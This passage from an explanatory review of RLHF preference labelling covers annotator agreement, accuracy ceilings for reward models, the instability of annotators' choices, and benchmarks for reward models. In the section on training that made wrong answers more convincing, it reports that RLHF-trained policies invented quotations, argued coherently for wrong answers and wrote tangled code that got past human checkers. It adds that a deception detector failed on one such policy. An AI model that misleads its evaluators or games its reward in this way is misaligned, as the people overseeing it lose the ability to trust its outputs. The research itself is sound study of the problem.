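| | | Annotators with researchers | 77% raw |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (historical) | Answers to varied prompts | Annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% raw |
| | | A separate, unscreened group | 77.3% raw |
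| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | MultiPref, 10,000 pairs of chat answers | Four annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| | HelpSteer2, 12,000 pairs of chat answers | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | 720 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, ties allowed | Two students per pair | 59% raw, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | 5,651 pairs of long research reports | Three experts per pair | 71.4% raw, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
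| *IsoVRBench*, 2026 | 240 pairs of generated videos | Human raters | 59.4% raw, Fleiss' kappa 0.18 |

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people see, so these figures don't rank the projects by quality. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The team also left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task harder by keeping only the two best reports on each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. In *IsoVRBench*, people scored between 84% and 100% on test pairs built by changing how a video was generated, for example by using fewer steps or a weaker model. They agreed far less about which of two trained video generators had done better.

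Agreement also varies by subject. Among the research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. By the rule above, these values correspond to raw agreement of about 67% to 75%.

The choice of annotators has a less predictable effect. Lv and colleagues admitted experts only after they had matched at least 80% of the researchers' labels on practice pairs, and paused anyone who later fell below 80% on hidden test items. This probably raised agreement. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports higher agreement among unscreened annotators than among those OpenAI had screened. Perhaps the unscreened annotators saw easier items or relied on simpler cues, so higher agreement need not mean more careful labelling.

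The same labels can also give a higher or lower agreement figure depending on the statistic. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the research reports. When they split 2–1, one of the three pairs of experts still agreed, so pairwise agreement was about 72%, close to the 71.4% above.

### Does agreement cap a reward model's accuracy?

Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Their own system identified the preferred report 65.7% of the time, and they attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But a model could exceed 71.4% by predicting what most annotators would choose, since the majority view matches individual labels at least as often as individuals match each other.

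For a given pair, let q be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular answer, so q lies between 0.5 and 1. Two randomly chosen annotators agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always predicts the popular answer matches one annotator's label with probability q. Now let d = 2q − 1 be the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Then, for that pair,

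agreement = (1 + d²) / 2

model's accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

If agreement averaged over all pairs is a, the average of d² must be 2a − 1. The average of d can still vary, within two limits:

- **Lower limit.** Since d is never more than 1, d is at least as large as d². Its average is therefore at least 2a − 1, and the model's accuracy is at least a.
- **Upper limit.** The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The average of d is therefore at most √(2a − 1), and the model's accuracy is at most (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

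If two annotators agree on 71.4% of pairs on average, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against individual annotators' labels is between 71.4% and 82.7%. The ceiling is 71.4% if annotators are unanimous on 42.8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82.7% if they split about 83 to 17 on every pair. Both cases produce the same agreement rate, so a developer can use that rate to find the lowest possible ceiling but not the actual one.

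The ceiling can be higher still if the test labels are majority votes, as they were in this study. If 83% of experts favour one report, a majority of three experts will choose it 92% of the time. The best possible score would then be between 71.4% and 92%, so a model that scores 65.7% may be 6 to 26 points below it. Three votes per pair aren't enough to determine where the ceiling lies, because with two options the share of unanimous pairs follows directly from the agreement rate. Four or more votes per pair would help.

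InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of the annotators who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those annotators matched each other (72.6%). With that level of agreement between annotators, the highest match rate a reward model could reach is somewhere between 72.6% and 84%, so these similar rates don't show that the reward models had learned all they could.

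In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 generated images. On average, two people gave an image exactly the same score 57.6% of the time, while the judge matched the majority's score 67.9% of the time. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two people. Combining several people's scores removes individual quirks and makes the result easier for anyone to predict, so these figures don't show that the judge is better than a person. The judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four people, while each person's correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

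Estimates of the ceiling can also be too high. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare pairs of images from four generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. They estimated a single designer's accuracy at 74.1%, the average share of the panel that voted with the majority. But each designer's own vote counts towards that majority, so five people voting at random would score 69%. The panel was unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. If each designer is compared only with the other four, and a tie counts as half, the accuracy falls to about 60%. Their small trained model matched the five-person majority 61.1% of the time, so it may already have been predicting the panel about as well as a designer could.

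### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement may mean that someone made a mistake, that the prompt was ambiguous, or that people want different things. Some evidence suggests that mistakes are one cause. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of summary comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion can reveal a missed detail or a different reading of the instructions, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague.

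Zhang and colleagues argue that most serious disagreements reflect individual taste. They looked at pairs where annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then developed ten categories of causes from 100 such pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers classified another 50 from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common were:

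| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got answers of 356 and 53 words. Another told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the software in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

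This is good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about many of these pairs, but weaker evidence about why the annotators did. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and an annotator who preferred the short answer about necklaces may have had some other reason. The researchers agreed moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also excluded cases where everyone's preference was slight, which probably include many near-ties that annotators decided almost at random. Their conclusion therefore applies to strong disagreements and may not hold for weaker ones.

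Annotators may also see the same thing but differ in strictness. Zhu and colleagues' designers marked each image as having no, minor or major hallucinations, meaning content that the brief had not asked for. The share marked major ranged from 3% for one designer to 26% for another. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.141 on one panel and 0.165 on the other, but on more than half of the images the only disagreement was between "none" and "minor". Comparing two images avoids this problem, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still prefer the same image.

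Zhu and colleagues tried to separate random variation from lasting differences in taste by counting Condorcet cycles in the panels' majority preferences. Five people ranking four images at random would produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. The researchers expected camps with different tastes to produce more cycles, and a weak shared taste to produce fewer. The observed rates ranged from 6.2% to 15%, and on four of the nine criteria they were significantly below 21.1%. The researchers concluded that the designers shared a weak common ranking and did not form camps.

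However, the test can't rule out that the designers are split into two camps. If three designers rank the images one way and the other two rank them another way, the larger camp wins every comparison and no cycle can occur. Cycles require at least three different rankings. A more direct test would check whether the same designers agree with each other on new images, or whether each designer makes the same choice when shown a pair again.

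### Do comparisons produce more agreement than ratings?

RLHF projects adopted comparisons partly because people seemed to make them more consistently than they rated single answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 pairs of answers to the same prompt, half from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and half from the harmlessness part. They had 33 computer science students rate each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the two answers in each pair. The same two students did both tasks for each item.

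Agreement between the two students was similar for ratings and comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, which also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences by checking which answer had the higher score, the students agreed 54% of the time, compared with 59% for direct choices. After correcting for chance, the gap nearly disappeared, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.40. Comparisons therefore had no clear advantage here, although the students' instructions were deliberately general, and annotators with a detailed guide might do better at either task.

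The two formats often produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%.

They conclude that disagreement depends more on how researchers set up the task than on the item. That may be right, but nobody repeated either task in the same format. If students often made careless mistakes, different items would look ambiguous each time even if the format stayed the same. The result does show that the items annotators disagreed on in one round of labelling, with two people per item, are a poor guide to which items are inherently ambiguous.

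### Removing contested pairs or keeping them

Removing contested items always raises measured agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped their ambiguous items, about a tenth of the data, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They take this as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality, but the increase doesn't show whether the remaining labels are right. Two people who chose labels by tossing coins would have a kappa of 1 if every item on which they differed were removed. NVIDIA's original public release of HelpSteer2 also leaves out items with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from it will be higher than the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found with all the annotations.

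Filtering also changes what a reward model learns. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer has many pairs like this one, each with three independent labels. The score gap that best fits the data depends on which labels the developer uses:

| Labels used for training | Share favouring the more popular answer | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual label | 67% | 0.69 |
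| The majority vote of three | 74% | 1.05 |
| Only pairs with a unanimous vote | 89% | 2.08 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs triples the score gap, even though opinion is split in the same proportion on all of them. If the minority labels are mistakes, the larger gap is an improvement because it brings the score closer to careful annotators' judgments. If they reflect real differences in taste, the reward model becomes far too confident, and training will push the policy harder towards the majority's preference.

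Keeping every annotator's label doesn't help a reward model capture disagreement if the model outputs only a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority votes and on all the individual labels, then tested them on 500 pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The models trained on majority votes predicted individual labels with 66.3% accuracy on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for those trained on all labels. Neither version could identify strongly contested pairs. Treating a small score gap as a sign of disagreement worked slightly worse than guessing.

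Distributional reward models made better use of the extra labels. Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance version, which also learned from ties and the strength of each preference, was as accurate as the best single-score model on both datasets. It was also better at recognising contested pairs. Given one contested and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it would rank the contested one as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the single-score model trained on majority votes. A rate of 61.5% is well short of reliable, but the improvement suggests that disagreement contains information a majority vote discards.

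Another option is to collect more labels only for contested items. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried a version of this by combining the students' ratings and choices. On the ambiguous items, Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which is still no better than chance, so the extra labels didn't produce a clear winner. This may not have been a fair test because the extra labels came from the same two people, whereas new annotators could show whether one of the original two was unusual.

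Removing contested pairs is easier to justify when testing models than when training them. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which human annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs on which they agreed. They then used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured complying. A model designed to refuse such requests would therefore lose points for a policy that many people support. Removing such pairs from training data, however, would leave the reward model with fewer examples of when and how to refuse.

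## Experiments on whether annotators' answers reflect stable preferences

Annotators can agree because they share a bad habit, such as not reading to the end, or by chance when none of them has a real opinion. To test whether labels reflect views the annotators actually hold, researchers have asked the same person the same question twice, reworded the question, watched people read, and compared judgments with known answers.

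### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers faced this problem long before RLHF, and Ghafouri and colleagues draw on their work. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. An annotator who has to score a chatbot's reply to "Hello" may also have no opinion about it.

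Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form while answering from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the evidence in 1995. In some experiments, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A constructed preference carries some information about what a person values, but a different question might have produced a different answer.

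Annotators may also read the instructions differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each may give the same answer every time, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference in interpretation. Researchers would have to ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or look for groups whose answers to the same items differ systematically.

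Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent annotators in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They used text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

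In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The researchers attributed the last case to a real but unsettled opinion.

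The paired scores in PluriHarms came from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In three of these pairs, both prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of people's paired scores for them differed by more than 30 points. Gaps this large occurred in 5.0% of paired scores for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator gave 100 to one of the reactor requests and 0 to the reworded version.

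### How much of the inconsistency is real

The headline rates are weaker evidence than these examples. The other four pairs of PluriHarms prompts differed in ways that ought to change the score, such as whether a question about gaining a child's trust online concerned under-12s or teenagers. On those pairs, 27% of the paired scores were more than 15 points apart in the direction the researchers expected, which accounts for about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. The three pairs with equivalent prompts give a fairer figure of 29% of scores differing by more than 15 points. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have read one reactor prompt as being about sabotage and the other as being about performance.

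The inconsistency rate in PRISM depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool of pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. Similar prompts can also receive different replies, and only 65 of the original 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies.

The 44 identical cases avoid this difficulty, but the researchers selected them because the scores differed, so these cases don't show how often people score the same reply consistently. The labels are also interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues inferred a non-attitude partly from the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. A careless annotator would produce the same scores, and so might someone who scores each reply relative to whatever else is on the screen.

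They also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict on a prompt. For this they used a different measure of consistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's scores. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

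This measure can penalise careful annotators. Suppose three prompts about self-harm range from mild to severe. An annotator who scores them 20, 50 and 90 will look less consistent than one who gives all three 95, and the second will also look stricter. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from the measure itself. In the paper's more detailed simulation, which drew five annotators at a time, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Some prompts may be so close to the dividing line that almost any change of annotators would change the verdict. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have helped to test this explanation.

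### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a cleaner but small test. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on stored information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Comparisons repeated | Same answer preferred again |
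|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

The participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers chose pairs that differed substantially, so vague prompts and near-identical answers probably don't explain much of the change. But participants could also say that two answers were about the same, so some of the 32% may have lost their preference without reversing it.

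If people chose their usual favourite with the same probability every time, a repeat rate of 68% would imply a probability of 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators choose at random 10% of the time, which would give a repeat rate of at least 90%, so people judging chatbot answers may be far noisier than they assumed. With 75 comparisons, however, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

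People are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pair in the opposite order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. That margin would be lenient for preference labels, because a one-point move can turn a slight preference into none. The result still shows that people can be consistent with themselves on a task where they often disagree with each other.

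### Does the noise average out?

Individual inconsistency may matter little for RLHF if it cancels out over thousands of labels, and there is good evidence that averages can be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The reliability of these estimates was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they weren't. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 items from an earlier round, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. Another 30 people saw slightly different wording, and the correlation was 0.97. These participants judged how likely a conclusion was, which may be easier to do consistently than judging which answer is better.

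Ghafouri and colleagues answer that errors don't cancel if they lean in one direction. Their main evidence is that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, which is open to the objection above. The individual PluriHarms prompts are better evidence. Between two wordings of a question about security research, 22.2% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, with averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's scores in one direction overall. Adding annotators would have measured that 15-point difference more precisely but not removed it.

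They also consider a simpler explanation, that the annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. They also find that age, education, politics and other traits barely predict who will be inconsistent. These findings make it unlikely that a few bad workers are responsible, but they are weaker evidence against ordinary lapses, since even a conscientious person may pay less attention to the fifth greeting of the day.

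Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, so their results don't show how much any of this affects one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after deliberately reversing some labels. With a random 10% reversed, ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The scores degraded at lower error rates than the ranking did. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at about 16% wrong labels for one model and 33% for a larger one.

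The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs were mislabeled. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking of 23% of test pairs, compared with 40% when he reversed the 30% with the narrowest gaps. Annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but one who guessed would still label half of them correctly. Random mistakes therefore do less damage than this test suggests, though a shared tendency to choose the worse answer in close pairs could do as much.

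### How annotators read and explain their choices

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked people's reading to study how they arrive at a choice. They blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF helpfulness comparisons, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people and had three judge each pair.

Annotators often made up their minds before the end. They skipped few words at the start of an answer and more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. They reread text in 54% of comparisons, most often in the answer they went on to choose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were confirming their choice rather than looking for faults in it. Someone who reads this way could easily miss an error near the end of a long answer.

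Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed read more slowly and switched between the two answers more often, which may mean the pair was difficult. But both groups read about the same share of the words (57% for those who disagreed and 58% for those who agreed), so skimming doesn't explain the disagreement. The blurred text may have encouraged skipping because it took more effort to read. The researchers suggest asking questions about the later part of each answer, but they didn't test whether this would improve the labels.

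The participants chose the same answer as the original HH-RLHF annotator 59% of the time. In a separate experiment, Wu's participants did so 56.1% of the time. Random guesses would match 50% of the time, so a single label in this widely used dataset is a weak predictor of what the next person would choose.

Wu also tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of HH-RLHF answers and sometimes had to explain their decision. Four times per annotator, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Annotators failed to object in 91% of these 200 cases. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

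This phenomenon, choice blindness, first appeared in a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. Wu takes his result as evidence that annotators' preferences are unstable, but people may forget the details of an unfamiliar text and still have had good reasons for choosing it. AI raters counted a swap as noticed only if the participant's explanation explicitly objected to it. Some explanations described the original answer even though the page showed the other one, and nine participants who had raised no objection later described the swap.

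Ordinary annotation projects also don't swap people's choices, so their labels would have been unaffected. The experiment gives more reason to doubt the written explanations that several projects collect as a check on quality, because people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made.

### What sways a judge

Research from before 2025 identified several features that can sway people regardless of an answer's quality, and position is one of the oldest. Wu describes a well-known experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. De Langis and colleagues looked for the same effect in their comparisons of chatbot answers and found no tendency to choose the first or the second. Developers can randomise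 the order to stop any position bias from favouring one model, but the bias would still add noise to individual labels.

Randomising the order of answers doesn't remove biases caused by features of the answers themselves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long-winded. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the HH-RLHF labels and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. The users in this dataset were the annotators. Patterns in existing labels can't prove that agreement caused the preference, since a reply may agree with the user because the user is right. Reward models trained on these choices can learn the same biases. Sharma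 and colleagues also found that optimising a policy against such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A bias in human judgment becomes more serious if training teaches a policy to exploit it. Wen and colleagues tested for this in 2024 on two tasks with known answers. In one, a policy based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained the policies with PPO and then asked people whether outputs from before and after training were correct.

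The 35 people who judged the story questions were experienced readers with three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs were engineering or computer science students with ten minutes, and they could run the code on their own tests. All of them earned more for correct judgments, and none knew which policy had produced an output.

| Task | Source of the reward | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
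|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Whether the program passed the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although hardly more of them were correct. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so people weren't just facing harder questions. They also spent about as long on each judgment as before, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations from the stories and argued more coherently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

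*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the earlier paper's training. The code cut each story off after a small fraction of its length, and in about 86–88% of cases the policy could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was true.

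A rerun of the Chatbot Arena version used the full story, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, according to the full critique. Without the story but with the other two changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information was therefore a large part of the problem, but the choice of model or the written reasoning mattered too.

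Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique that many companies also cut off long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either. This fairly describes some annotation work, but their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention these restrictions.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests or the other two versions of the experiment. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of its result. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence that people become worse judges when a policy has learned to give convincing but wrong answers. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies, because a policy that can find the correct answer is less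 likely to learn to fake one.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Asking some questions twice is the most direct way to check for unstable preferences. Based on its own results, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to build and test its reward model, which left 291 comparisons. It didn't show that this produced a better reward model than keeping the slight preferences would have, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence labels were still worth keeping.

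Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to judge individuals reliably. Someone who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 items. Repeats are more useful for estimating consistency across a whole project, or for finding kinds of question that nobody answers consistently.

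Expertise only partly protected evaluators from mistakes in Wen and colleagues' study. The programmers could run the code, yet they misjudged almost half of the trained policy's programs. Time and access to evidence may matter more. Panels of people with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the story questions, and search and AI tools made the Skywork annotators' labels much more useful.

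Language models can also write critiques that point out possible errors, or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which people need the most help with. They tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar detector identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but this kind of detector did little better than guessing on the policy Wen and colleagues trained.

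AI judges that replace human annotators can also give unstable answers. Wu had language models choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. A judge that labels each pair only once would not face this pressure. But if a developer asks the judge to double-check its verdict, the wording of the request alone could change the label.

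## Benchmark tests of reward models on fixed answers

Before training a policy, a developer can check a reward model against answers that someone has already labelled. The check takes minutes. Every reward model scores the same answers, so the results are easy to compare. But the policy will later write answers that were not in the test.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The oldest check is ranking accuracy on held-out data, the preference pairs that a developer keeps out of the reward model's training. These pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a good result may not carry over to new kinds of prompt or to answers from other models. The check also can't expose a shortcut that works equally well on both sets. If annotators chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a program that always picked the longer answer would be 70% accurate on the held-out pairs.

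*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on test sets from older preference datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries. The six models that led its overall ranking averaged 71–75% accuracy on these sets. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO, which can rank answers by its implicit reward, averaged only 52.8%, although it was right on 97.5% of a set of easy chat pairs. Some developers had trained their reward models on the matching training sets, but other models scored nearly as well without that training.

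### Calibration

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two answers' scores. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scored answer, and calibration measures how well these probabilities match annotators' choices. To check it, a developer groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and counts how often annotators chose the higher-scored answer. If the model is well calibrated, they chose it in about 73% of the pairs with predictions near 73%.

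Suppose two reward models rank the same 200 pairs in the same way, but every score gap is twice as large in model Y as in model X:

| Pairs | Annotators chose the higher-scored answer | Model X predicts | Model Y predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 close pairs | 73% | 73% (gap of 1) | 88% (gap of 2) |
| 100 clearer pairs | 88% | 88% (gap of 2) | 98% (gap of 4) |

Both models have a ranking accuracy of 80.5%. X is well calibrated, while Y is overconfident by about 13 percentage points on average. The wider gaps between Y's scores would push a policy harder in training. Here the developer could fix Y's overconfidence by dividing all its scores by 2, but no single divisor works for a model that is overconfident on some kinds of pair and underconfident on others.

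A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for training. This is true of a model that gives both answers in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred, when the order of the answers is random. Calibration also describes groups of pairs, not individual pairs. If a well-calibrated model gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance in a group of pairs, it could be that 73% of people prefer that answer in each pair, or that everyone agrees on each pair and the model is wrong about 27% of the pairs.

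### RewardBench and its ceiling

RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in March 2024, became the most widely used benchmark for reward models. It measures ranking accuracy on 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs in which one answer was better for a checkable reason, such as a factual error or bug in the other.

RewardBench takes most of its material from existing tests of language models. Many of the ordinary chat pairs compare an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. In some of the harder chat pairs, the worse answer is fluent but responds to a slightly different question. The safety pairs test whether a reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests without also preferring refusals of harmless ones. The reasoning pairs contrast working programs with buggy ones,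 and correct mathematical solutions with wrong ones.

Some parts of the benchmark were easy from the start. One leading model scored 99.4% on ordinary chat, but no leading model scored above 76.8% on hard chat. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91% of one set of natural chat comparisons correctly, but only 31.3% of pairs in which the rejected answer responded to a related prompt instead of the one given. Guessing would give 50%, so on those pairs the model tended to prefer the answer to the wrong prompt.

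According to Zhilin Wang's *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025), the top overall score rose from 86% at launch to over 95% by December 2024. Wang, who was first author on the HelpSteer2 paper, estimates that only about 95% of the benchmark's labels are correct. If so, a model could score above that level only by reproducing labeling mistakes. Even with perfect labels, chance could move a score of 95% on about 3,000 pairs by 0.8 points in either direction, so small differences between the top models were weak evidence that one was better.

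Reusing old material also introduced shortcuts. In the mathematics pairs, every correct solution had its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could pick the correct solution from the formatting alone. Zhilin Wang adds that GPT-4 had supplied the labels for many of the hard chat pairs, and that reward models trained on GPT-4's labels performed differently on the GPT-4-labelled and human-labelled parts. Reward models may also have been trained on prompts from public tests.

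### Changing style or wording

A reward model can't score well by recognising a style if the right and wrong answers differ only in content. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write most of both the right and the wrong answers to about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Some wrong answers differ from the right one by a single word. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

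GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Matching three right answers with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. These fall into three levels, and the table shows the results for the model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

| Level | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
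| Easy | The right answer has the more elaborate style | 89.0% |
| Normal | Both answers have the same style | 74.7% |
| Hard | The wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 46.6% |

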